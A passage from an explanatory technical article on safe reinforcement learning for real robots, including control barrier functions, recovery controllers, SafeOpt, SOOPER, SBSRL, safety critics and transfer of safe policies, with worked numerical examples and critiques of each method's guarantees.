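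The CBF-RL policy went up and down indoor steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the method caught its feet on the risers and stumbled. The barrier may not explain all of this difference, because the stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised force on the swinging foot.

Training included no trials on the real robot, so it caused no real falls. However, the researchers don't report how many hardware attempts they made afterward or how many failed. The videos and plots show that the G1 can avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter, but not how reliably it does so.

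### What the robot loses without the filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the filter out at run time. A humanoid has limited computing power and little time for each decision, and its noisy sensors make the filter's calculations unreliable. They also argue that a filter can make the robot's behaviour too conservative if the policy has not learned the rule.

The computing argument is weak for a single rule, because the paper's own formula gives the filtered action with a few multiplications. The sensor argument is stronger, and it is decisive for stairs. The simulator provides the exact position of the next step, but the real G1 climbed using only what it could sense from its own joints and motion, so a filter would have had no distance measurement to use. For obstacles, the robot already had camera measurements, so a filter was at least possible.

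Removing the filter raised the number of failures in the point-robot test from 10 to 73 in 1,000, and it also removes the formal guarantee. If the filter is on, the model is correct and the sensors are accurate, the robot obeys the rule at every step, which is Level III on Brunke and colleagues' scale. A reward term only encourages the policy to propose safe actions, which is Level I. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a filter's guarantee applies to the filtered action and the policy doesn't inherit it, so the filter has to stay on to keep the guarantee.

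A robot can keep its safety filter after training without becoming worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the robot's environment during and after training. It proves that a policy trained this way can still become the best of all safe policies if the filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. Few real filters meet these conditions exactly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and at run time. It says the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections because it experiences their effects.

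A safety filter is more likely to cause trouble when engineers add it to a policy that trained without one. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found that a barrier filter often pushed a robot into unfamiliar situations from which its policy struggled to recover. A filter that instead slows the robot down while keeping it on its planned path had a 51% higher success rate in simulation.

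Training with both the filter and the reward term, then keeping the filter on afterwards, therefore looks like the best choice wherever the robot can measure $h$. This combination scored 99.0% in the point-robot test. The G1 hardware experiments didn't test it, because they all ran with the filter off.

### A quadruped with a recovery controller

CBF-RL's filter corrected the actions of simulated robots. Two older lines of work addressed the harder problem of protecting a real robot while its policy is still changing.

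In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google let a Unitree A1 quadruped learn on hardware with a second controller ready to take over. They listed the states in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover. The A1 was in such a state if its body height was outside 0.2 to 0.3 metres, it tilted more than 15 degrees forwards or sideways, it moved sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second, or it rolled sideways faster than 0.5 radians per second. The researchers based the first version of this list on a theory of when a legged robot can catch itself, then adjusted it while a random policy drove the real A1.

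Fixed thresholds determined when the robot had entered one of these states. The recovery controller then took over, and the policy lost a point for each step until it regained control. An approximate model of the robot's movement predicted what would happen if the policy took back control, and these predictions were meant to determine when the recovery ended. In simulation, the recovery controller kept control until the predicted states were all safe.

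Looking further ahead made the simulated robot safer but more restricted. The researchers trained it to walk with its feet close together, which makes it less stable. When it looked 0.16 seconds ahead, it fell 335 times in 13,600 attempts. At 0.32 seconds, the falls dropped to 204, but the robot used the recovery controller about two thirds more often and its average reward decreased by 9%.

The real A1 didn't have the computing power to look ahead, so each recovery simply lasted one second. These were the results:

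| Task | Training data | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with less energy | 45 min | 0 | From 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy than its usual trot |
| Walk with feet close together | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than usual |
| Balance on two legs | 28 min | 4 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps on two legs |

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) compares the recovery controller to training wheels. The comparison fits the first two tasks, because the policy relied on the controller less as it learned. In the balancing task, the controller was still running the robot for most steps at the end of training, even though the policy had first been trained in simulation.

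HoneyBadger, by contrast, fell 15 times while learning to walk forward on an office floor with joint-angle commands, but it had to learn the gait itself. The A1 already had a controller that could walk, and its policy adjusted details such as step frequency and foot placement. Both real-world walking policies started without prior training, but they relied on far more engineering.

The safety claim is based on the thresholds, the recovery controller and the robot's record on hardware, and there is no proof that the robot won't fall. It did not fall in the 74 minutes of the two walking tasks, which is good, but at 95% confidence that result is still consistent with a true rate as high as one fall every 25 minutes.

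### Learning only among permitted movements

Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, built safety rules into the actions themselves. Their method, ATACOM, adds an extra variable $\mu$ to each rule, which turns a limit into an equation. For a robot at distance $x$ from a wall, the rule that $x$ must be at least 0.1 metres becomes

$$0.1-x+\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2=0$$

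As the robot moves, $\mu$ must change to keep the equation true, so $\dot x=\mu\dot\mu$. At 0.5 metres from the wall, $\mu$ is about 0.89. At 0.11 metres it is 0.14, so the same rate of change in $\mu$ moves the robot less than a sixth as fast. At 0.1 metres, $\mu$ is zero and the robot can't go any closer.

With several joints and rules, the points that satisfy all the equations form a curved surface called the constraint manifold. The policy can choose only directions along this surface. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an explanation by the same researchers, compares this to a point on a sphere, which stays on the sphere if it always moves at a tangent. The robot can then explore randomly from the first attempt, without a cautious starting policy or a recovery controller.

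The 2021 tests took place only in simulation, with a perfectly accurate model of the robot. In one, a virtual seven-jointed KUKA arm learned to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. Small violations still occurred because a computer sends commands at intervals, and each straight step leaves the curved surface slightly. An added correction pulled the robot back. Learning worked when the program applied this correction at least every 0.004 seconds, but went poorly when it did so every 0.02 seconds.

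Three years later, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues used the method on a real KUKA arm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024). They trained the policy in simulation first because they estimated that learning from scratch would take more than 100 hours on the robot. The policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones. It then learned from 3,000 attempts on the real table over about 24 hours, while a second robot arm reset the puck. Its success rate first dropped below 12% and then rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planning program.

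The arm had 21 limits, which kept its joints in range and its mallet, wrist and elbow clear of the table. The largest violation in the regular evaluations was close to zero. This is much better evidence of safe learning on hardware than the G1 experiments provide, because the policy changed a lot while the limits still held. The evidence comes from an arm bolted in place, whose movements engineers can model accurately, next to a table that doesn't move.

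Errors in the model weaken this protection. In simulation, when the model had the arm's correct top speed, 0.1% of training attempts broke a limit. Models that overstated the speed generally led to more violations than models that understated it. Understating the speed is therefore safer, though the arm then hits the puck more slowly.

Moving obstacles were harder still. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues simulated a robot among ten obstacles that circled at up to 1.5 times its own top speed. It reached its target without a collision in 87% of runs when it was given the obstacles' exact velocities, in 58% when it estimated them from noisy positions, and in 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. It sometimes failed even with exact velocities, partly because ATACOM checks one step at a time. A robot can take only permitted steps and still have no safe step left once several obstacles close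 in. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests an extension of ATACOM on three simulated tasks.

### Dangers that nobody can write down

All these methods require someone to define the danger as a quantity, and the robot must either measure that quantity or have trained in a simulator that could. Distance to a wall and the tilt of a body are easy to define, but the force that cracks a particular USB socket is not, because it varies with the socket and the angle of the plug. The arm may be able to learn that force only by breaking a socket.

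People are difficult for the same reason, since a cylinder like those the G1 team used for obstacles doesn't cover an outstretched arm. Certified safety functions in factories avoid the problem by keeping people away from moving robots. For example, a light curtain stops the machine when somebody crosses it.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a danger with an image instead of a formula. In one test, a person steered a robot that swept chocolates across a surface, and the filter intervened only when the chocolates came close to the forbidden area in the image. An image makes a danger easier to describe, but somebody still has to know about the danger beforehand. A robot can also learn from data which situations are dangerous, but it then needs examples of things going wrong.

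## Improving on a safe but cautious policy: a race car that learns on the track

Engineers often have a controller that is safe but performs poorly. A robot can start from that controller and look for improvements without engineers having to write a rule for each danger. To tell which changes are safe before trying them, the robot needs a way to predict how badly each one could turn out.

### SafeOpt on a quadrotor

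SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a controller by testing different settings on the real machine. It starts with a setting that engineers know is safe and tests another only if the measurements so far show that it must be safe too.

Suppose a controller has a single setting. At 1.0 it scores at least 5, and engineers count any score below 2 as unsafe. They also know that the score changes by at most 4 per unit of the setting. The score can drop by 3 before it reaches the minimum, which takes a change of at least 3/4, or 0.75. Every setting from 0.25 to 1.75 is therefore safe, although nobody has tested any of them except 1.0. In general, a new setting $a'$ is safe if

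$$\ell(a)-L\,|a'-a|\ \ge\ J_{\min}$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is the lowest score consistent with the measurements at a tested setting $a$, $L$ is the steepest possible slope and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest safe score.

Each test can widen the safe range. If the controller scores at least 6 at a setting of 1.75, settings up to 2.75 become safe to test. If it scores only 2 there, the test was still safe, but the range doesn't grow in that direction. SafeOpt also can't skip past unsafe settings. If every setting between 3 and 4 scores below 2, it will never try 6, even if 6 would score 9. It looks for the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best one overall.

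Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt on a small drone with four rotors. The controller tilts the drone to move it to a target position $r$:

$$u=k_1(x-r)+k_2\,\dot x$$

Here $u$ is the commanded tilt, $x$ the position and $\dot x$ the speed. The algorithm tuned the two gains, $k_1$ and $k_2$. In each test the drone had to move one metre and was scored on how well it did so in five seconds. A low score counted as unsafe because unstable flight usually scores badly. The researchers set the minimum slightly below the starting controller's score because otherwise no neighbouring setting could have qualified as safe.

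They removed the slope limit $L$, which they considered one more number to tune, and instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested setting a predicted score and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. A setting counted as safe if its predicted score minus two standard deviations was above the minimum. The program then picked the most uncertain safe setting that might either be the best so far or show that more settings were safe.

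The first tests used gains close to the starting ones. Later tests spread out to enlarge the safe region, and the last ones concentrated on the best part of it. After 30 tests, or two and a half minutes of scored flying, the drone moved to its target quickly and smoothly, and no test had scored below the minimum. An ordinary version of the method would have started with the pair of gains whose performance was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

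SafeOpt suits controllers with only a few settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues allowed 100 values for each of two gains, which gives 10,000 pairs to check. Six gains would give a trillion combinations, and a neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers or more. SafeOpt also reduces a whole flight to one score, so it can't learn from events during the flight or intervene partway through if something is going wrong.

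### How smooth is the score?

A margin of two standard deviations is a rule of thumb, and SafeOpt loses its guarantee when it is used. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that every implementation they know of replaces the theoretically valid margin with a constant, usually 2. In their numerical experiments, the true score sometimes fell well outside such margins. Even if the statistical model is exactly right, a score has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below its prediction. If 30 independent tests were all right at the limit, the chance of at least one unsafe test would be about 50%. The drone's risk was lower because its tests were not all at the limit, but nobody calculated that risk.

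A valid margin exists, but it requires an upper limit on the unknown function's RKHS norm, which measures how complicated the function is. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently cannot derive this limit from what they know about a machine. In their experiments, setting the limit too low led to significant safety violations.

They propose returning to the slope limit and combining it with a limit on measurement error. Engineers can sometimes obtain a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, and they can at least discuss whether it is plausible. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind this work, reports that this method was safe and outperformed existing ones on several classes of test functions. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and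 proposes estimating the norm from data instead, with a statistical guarantee.

The objection is serious because safe tests can't reveal how steep the score is outside the safe region. In the one-setting example, if the true slope were 8 instead of 4, the score at 1.75 could be −1, and the algorithm would find out only by testing that setting. Similarly, a drone controller may work well up to some gain and become unstable just beyond it. The slope limit is therefore the kind of prior knowledge that the two-button proof requires, and the algorithm's safety depends on that number being correct.

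### When the prior policy takes over

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from a few settings to a whole neural-network policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER ("Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL"), starts with a cautious prior policy that keeps expected cost within the budget but earns little reward. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. In the main simulated tests, the prior policies came from SPiDR, which some of the same researchers had developed.

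As the robot runs, SOOPER learns a model of how it moves. The model is an ensemble of neural networks that each learn to predict the robot's next state. Their predictions tend to agree where the robot has collected a lot of data and differ where it has collected little. SOOPER therefore uses the standard deviation of the predictions, $\sigma_n$, to measure the model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task). This disagreement can shrink with every episode because the networks keep learning from the real robot, unlike the simulators whose disagreement SPiDR measures.

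Before each action, the program estimates the cost of taking that action once and letting the prior policy do everything afterwards:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right],\qquad s_0=s,\ a_0=a$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the prior policy, $c$ is the ordinary cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on uncertainty. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because every step with an uncertain result adds to the cost.

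The learned policy keeps control at step $t$ only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in this episode and $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

Suppose the budget is 10 and a race car has accumulated a cost of 6. Ignoring the discount, if the learned policy proposes an action with a predicted cost of 3, the total is 9 and the car carries it out. If the predicted cost is 5, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. That 5 might consist of 2 for likely knocks and 3 for uncertainty. After more driving, the uncertainty part might fall to 1. The same action would then have a predicted cost of 3, and the car could try it.

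The rule works because each permitted action leaves the car in a state from which the prior policy can finish the run within the budget. When the car had accumulated a cost of 6 and took the action with a predicted cost of 3, that 3 included everything the prior policy would add afterwards. If the learned policy next proposes something too risky, the prior policy can take over at an expected total of about 9. At the start of the run, the prior policy is assumed to be able to finish within the budget.

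The car can therefore go places the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy could get it out again. This gives it more freedom than copying the prior policy with small variations would.

### Learning to manage without the prior policy

Switching to the prior policy would protect the car but might not, by itself, teach it much. The point robot trained with a safety filter and no extra reward term headed straight for its goal and relied on the filter to avoid obstacles. A race car could come to rely on its prior policy in the same way.

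SOOPER prevents this through how it trains the policy. Most training takes place in imagined runs, in which the learned model predicts what the car would do. An imagined run ends as soon as the switching rule would hand over control, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there.

Suppose the prior policy earns 10 points by driving slowly round the tyres, and a dash between them would earn 30 if nothing stopped it. On the real track, the rule would stop the dash after 4 points and the prior policy would earn another 5 from there, for a total of 9. Because imagined runs end at the switch, training also values the dash at 9. A quick route that avoids the tyres without triggering the switch might earn 20, so the policy learns that route. If imagined runs continued past the switch, training would value the dash at 30, and the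 policy would keep choosing it.

Wendl and colleagues tested the effect of ending imagined runs early in two simulated tasks, a race car and a cart that swings up a pole. The learned policy kept running up high costs when the runs continued, but ending them early brought the costs down, and the prior policy took over less and less often.

This design also lets engineers train the policy with an ordinary RL algorithm, because the imagined runs have no safety budget. The researchers tried a variant that kept the switch but trained the policy with CRPO, one of the constrained algorithms used with SPiDR. It stayed safe, but learned more slowly and earned less reward.

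### Exploring and expanding

An ordinary learner explores optimistically, trying new actions because they might be good. A robot that has to stay safe can only try policies already known to be safe, and the best policy may not be among them.

Suppose the car has a known safe route to the left of some tyres, but the fastest route is to the right. The right-hand route needs a tight turn, and how the car will handle it is uncertain, so the rule forbids that route. If the car looks only for the best route among those already permitted, it will keep improving the one on the left. To make the right-hand route available, it has to practise tight turns somewhere harmless, even if that brings no reward at first. Wendl and colleagues call this expansion, because it enlarges the set of policies known to be safe. Similarly, SafeOpt sometimes tests a setting only because a good result would show that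 neighbouring settings are safe.

Some earlier methods handled expansion in a separate phase that ignored reward, so the robot could perform arbitrarily badly for a while. SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward in its imagined runs, so the policy is optimized for both reward and information at the same time. In the cart-and-pole task, a small bonus kept the policy to familiar behavior, while a large one made it spend too much time exploring.

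The researchers also prove a bound on regret, which is the total reward the robot misses by not having the best policy from the first episode:

$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big)\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the budget, and $\bar\pi_n$ is the policy that runs in episode $n$, including any steps under the prior policy. $\Gamma$ measures how much the robot could learn about its own behaviour from the data. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, running a hundred times as many episodes would raise the bound on the total shortfall tenfold and reduce the bound on the average to a tenth.

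Under this bound, the car must eventually get close to the best safe driving, and it can't drive badly for most of its training to get there. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the final policy. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it can't be used to calculate how many episodes the car needs.

### Results in simulation

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including a race car and a walking humanoid. Every method started from the same prior policy, which had been trained in a simulator with slightly different physics. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit, or more.

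Two of the other methods, CRPO and a standard primal-dual algorithm, don't guarantee safety during training, so their violations are expected. The third, SAILR, is a fairer comparison because it was designed for safe exploration and also ends training runs when a backup policy intervenes.

SOOPER also stayed within the budget when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although its theory assumes a milder kind of noise. In a version of the cart-and-pole task where the policy saw only camera images, SOOPER was the only method in the comparison that met the budget throughout learning, according to the project page by Wendl and colleagues.

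One experiment shows what the prior policy contributes besides safety. A simulated robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its prior policy had trained on. The researchers changed both the backup that took over in danger and the policy that the robot started learning from:

| Backup in danger | Learning starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | Prior policy | Learned well |
| Braking | Prior policy | Stayed within the budget but learned more slowly |
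| Prior policy | Random numbers | Had not converged after 200 episodes |
| Braking | Random numbers | Had not converged after 200 episodes |

When a prior policy served only as a backup, the robot still had to find the small goal by chance. The knowledge that kept the robot safe also helped it learn faster, which supports the practical case for transfer. The effect of the backup is less clear, because the versions with braking also used SAILR's switching rule instead of SOOPER's.

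### The race car

In the hardware test, a race car had much the same task as in the SPiDR experiments, with three tyres in front of the goal. The car received commands 60 times a second. A motion-capture system tracked its position, and delays in the tracking and steering made the task harder.

The car's prior policy came from a simulator based on the physics of driving. SOOPER then trained the policy further on data from the real car. The researchers repeated the experiment five times. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. They also trained the car with CRPO, which the project page describes as an unsafe baseline.

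In a second experiment, the team used the first prior policy to collect 25,000 steps of real data, roughly ten minutes of driving, and trained a new cautious prior policy on those recordings alone. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy without exceeding the budget. The prior knowledge therefore doesn't have to come directly from a simulator, although the policy used to collect the recordings had itself come from one.

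This is better evidence about safety during learning than most hardware experiments provide, because the researchers measured cost after every round of training and not just at the end. But the car could still hit a tyre and stay within the budget. As in the SPiDR tests, the cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so gentle contact added very little. The published curves show averages over the five repetitions, which can hide a bad run, and the paper doesn't report the number of collisions.

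### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget. The 95% is the chance that the model's error margins are right throughout training, not the share of runs without a crash.

The budget limits only the average cost, which is Level I on Brunke and colleagues' scale, so it still allows rare, severe collisions. Adding up the actual costs during a run helps against a series of small collisions, because each one reduces the remaining budget, but not against a single hard collision, which is over before the next check. The budget also resets with each episode, so with a budget of 10, a hundred episodes can accumulate a total cost of up to 1,000.

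The proof assumes that the prior policy is already safe. The policy must meet the budget in every version of the world that the initial model allows, and accumulate no more cost than the best policy from any state the car might reach. SOOPER can't create this safety, and any gap in the simulator that produced the prior policy carries over. If the simulator leaves out a patch of oil on the track, the prior policy may lose control there when it is supposed to rescue the car.

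The model's uncertainty must also be calibrated, meaning that the car's real behaviour always lies within the stated margins. Neural networks can't guarantee this. Like SPiDR's simulators, the networks in the ensemble can all make the same prediction and still be wrong. For example, if they have learned only from driving on a dry floor, they can all be wrong about a wet patch. The ensemble can learn from this mistake, which the simulators can't, but only after the car has skidded.

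The theory also requires smoothness, meaning known limits on how sharply the car's motion, reward and cost can change, and it needs the same kind of norm that Fiedler and colleagues say engineers can't derive. The race car's own cost function isn't smooth, because the cost jumps from zero just outside the edge of a tyre to the car's full kinetic energy just inside it. The safety argument might still hold, since the formula for the uncertainty weight uses only the largest possible cost, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover this jump.

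That formula also shows how far practice can be from theory:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost per step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations in the margin and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, seven state variables, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the weight is about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add 7.2 to the cost of a step, so two such steps would exceed a budget of 10. In an experiment on the cart-and-pole task, the researchers set the weight by hand. Higher weights kept the cost further below the limit but earned less reward.

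The car therefore ran an algorithm modelled on the one in the proof. Its safety record covers only five training runs and depended on the prior policy and on uncertainty estimates that worked well in these tests.

### Checking a policy against several possible cars

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, ETH Zurich, replaces the uncertainty penalty. The researchers argue that such penalties often make a robot too cautious. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws several possible models of the car from what it has learned so far and accepts a policy only if the policy stays within the budget in every model.

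Suppose the budget is 15 and five models predict that a policy's cost will be 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24. The average is 10, so a method that uses only the average would accept the policy. SBSRL rejects it because the real car might behave like the fifth model. Once data rule out that model, the policy may become acceptable.

The proof requires enough models for at least one to be very close to the real car. The number needed is

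$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2+\phi\right)}\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ is the limit on the norm and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $\delta=0.05$, seven state variables, $B=2$ and $\phi=1$, this comes to about four billion models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their small simulated tasks and 5 neural networks on the real car. They acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice. They also say plainly that the neural-network version "does not inherit the GP theorems" (GP stands for Gaussian process).

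SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement that a policy pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty on each run. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. Once no safe policy can meet it, the car has little left to learn and exploration ends. Engineers no longer have to balance a bonus against the reward, but they still have to choose the minimum.

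The theory guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those the car can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Routes to the left and right of a tyre may both be safe, while the routes between them hit the tyre. The car could then get from one to the other only if another series of safe policies connects them, for example one in which it first learns to stop short of the tyre. SafeOpt has the same limitation when unsafe settings lie between two safe ones.

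On hardware, the team used the same kind of race car and first trained the model on 25,000 steps recorded with a safe but mediocre policy. The cost budget was 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. In three runs of 75 episodes each, the car earned more reward than with the initial policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training. Vignola and colleagues also compared SBSRL with SOOPER in simulation, running each test 25 times from five different starting points. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods.

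Three repetitions on one car are too few to show which method is safer on real hardware. Vignola and colleagues also agree with the strict claim about prior knowledge, writing that no policy can be certified as safe without it. Their recorded data serve the same purpose as the simulator in SOOPER's first experiment.

Both methods also learn in separate episodes, so somebody has to return the car to the start after each one, and the budget applies only to the run itself. A delivery robot that works all day would have to return on its own, and it might start its next job with low batteries or in a spot where its prior policy isn't safe. Both teams list learning without resets as an open problem.

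## Learning what is dangerous before learning the task: a robot arm inserting a USB plug

The race car's prior policy was specific to one task, but many dangers stay the same when the task changes. An arm that moves from plugging in cables to stacking boxes still shouldn't hit the table or drop what it is holding. If a robot could learn these dangers once, where failures do little harm, it could avoid them from the start of each new task. Learning from examples might also cover dangers that engineers can't express as a formula, such as the force that cracks a particular socket.

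### Actions that are bad for every task

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for actions that turn out badly whatever the robot is trying to do. Their method starts with the Q-values of several tasks that the robot has already learned in the same surroundings. For each task $i$, it scores an action by how far it falls short of the best one:

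$$w_i(s,a)=\left|\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}{\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}\right|$$

Suppose a robot has learned to reach three different places in a room, and its best action is currently worth 10 on each task. The program scores each action by the fraction its value falls short of the best. Driving into the wall is worth 2, 3 and 1, so its scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Turning left is worth 10, 10 and 1, so its scores are 0, 0 and 0.9. The program then multiplies each action's average score by a measure of how even its scores are across tasks, which gives about 0.8 for driving into the wall and 0.27 for turning left. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks only driving into the wall as bad. It builds a separate set of Q-values from the marked actions, and when the robot explores a fourth task, it usually replaces any action whose Q-value in that set is below average.

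In their tests, this led to safer exploration than established algorithms did. But a low Q-value is only a rough sign of danger. The method also marks actions that just waste time on every task, and it may miss a shortcut that usually works but occasionally breaks the robot. The robot also had to learn the earlier tasks without this protection.

### Safety critics and recovery policies

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"), a method in which the robot learns what is dangerous from a signal that marks failures, such as a fall or a dropped object. The robot first practises where failures are acceptable, for example in simulation or while moving slowly, and trains a safety critic, a model that predicts how likely an action is to lead to a failure later. On a new task, the robot chooses only among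 actions whose predicted risk is below a limit.

The critic must be trained on examples of failure, but it overestimates risk if those examples come from an untrained policy. If such a policy takes a careful step near the edge of a table and then randomly walks off, the critic learns that the careful step was dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already blocks risky actions, so a careful step is usually followed by more careful steps. In simulated tests with a navigating robot, a quadruped and a five-fingered hand, SQRL substantially reduced failures on new tasks and made learning faster.

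Besides blocking dangerous actions, a robot needs a way to return to safety. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a recovery policy, which takes over when the critic's predicted risk is too high and tries to reduce it. The task policy then only has to pursue reward. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of violations, which people can collect under supervision, and both keep learning during the task.

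Suppose the task policy proposes moving towards an obstacle, and the recovery policy takes over and backs the robot away. If the program records only that the robot backed away, the task policy learns nothing about its proposal and may keep repeating it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with the actual outcome, as if moving forward had taken the robot backwards. This record is accurate for training the task policy, because the same proposal will lead to the same intervention next time.

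They tested the method on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research, which had to avoid an obstacle using images from an overhead camera. By their measure of task successes against violations, the method did three times as well as the next best one. In six simulated tasks, it did 2 to 20 times as well.

### Does protection transfer better than skill?

A fallback policy trained in one setting helps in another only if it still works there. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained two policies in simulation, one for walking and a protective one for staying upright. They also trained an estimator to predict how safe the robot would be if it took one more step with the walking policy and then switched to the protective policy.

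In a new setting, the robot begins with the protective policy in full control. A program then lowers the safety level at which the walking policy must give up control, one trial at a time, until the robot fails. It then does the same with the level at which the walking policy gets control back, so the robot fails at most twice.

The method assumes that the protective policy copes better with change than the walking policy does. Yu and colleagues tested this by moving three simulated robots to a different physics simulator. The walking policies kept the robots safe for 15% to 30% of the maximum time, compared with 75% to 100% for the protective policies. This makes sense for legged robots because standing still depends less on exact friction and motor delay than running does, but they acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for other tasks.

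A different search for the two levels found settings that performed better but caused 7 to 10 failures on average. All of these tests took place in simulation.

### Guides for a task nobody has chosen yet

Engineers may not know the robot's task when they train it. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called a guide to explore safely without a task reward, in a controlled environment where safety violations were allowed. Once the task is known, the guide helps keep a new policy, the student, safe. The student imitates the guide at first and relies on the guide less as it improves.

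According to Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, earlier safety guarantees for this kind of transfer assumed that everything relevant to safety works the same way in both environments. The reality gap makes that unlikely. They prove a version that allows for differences. Let $P_0$ describe how the training environment responds to actions, and let $U$ be the set of ways the real one might respond. The largest difference is

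$$\delta=\max_{P\in U}\|P-P_0\|$$

If the guide stays within its cost budget in every environment that differs from $P_0$ by at most $\delta$, it also stays within budget in the real environment. This guarantee requires the training and real environments to have the same actions, and the real budget to be at least as large as the training budget. There must also be a way to translate real states into training states without losing anything that affects safety.

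The theorem is correct but hard to use, because $\delta$ depends on the real environment, which nobody has measured yet. Zubia and colleagues make the guide more robust by disturbing its actions during training, but they have no general formula for how much disturbance is enough. The theorem also covers only a guide acting alone. In their algorithm, the student stays in control until the first cost occurs and the guide takes over, so the student can still cause that first violation.

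They tested the guides on a small simulated robot under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with each property between half and one and a half times its training value. In the easiest environment, which had one hazard and a cost budget of 5, a guide trained without disturbances had a cost of 805 in its worst combination, while one trained with random disturbances had a cost of 3.2. But only two of the guides in the published tables stayed within budget in their worst combination, both in that environment.

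A guide can also be safe and teach nothing, for example by standing still. Zubia and colleagues found one guide that was safe under all the physical conditions they tried but barely protected its student in the worst cases. Another guide kept its student safe almost from the first run, even though the robot was 50% heavier than in training and had half the friction.

### How SEVI decides when to step in

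When these methods rely on a learned estimate of danger, the estimate is least reliable in situations the robot has rarely seen. A critic can be wrong about an action without any sign that its estimate is unreliable. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty. Its main experiment has a Franka Research 3 arm pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a computer's motherboard.

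SEVI (from "Safe Evidential Real-World Reinforcement Learning") defines risk recursively, in the same way as SQRL:

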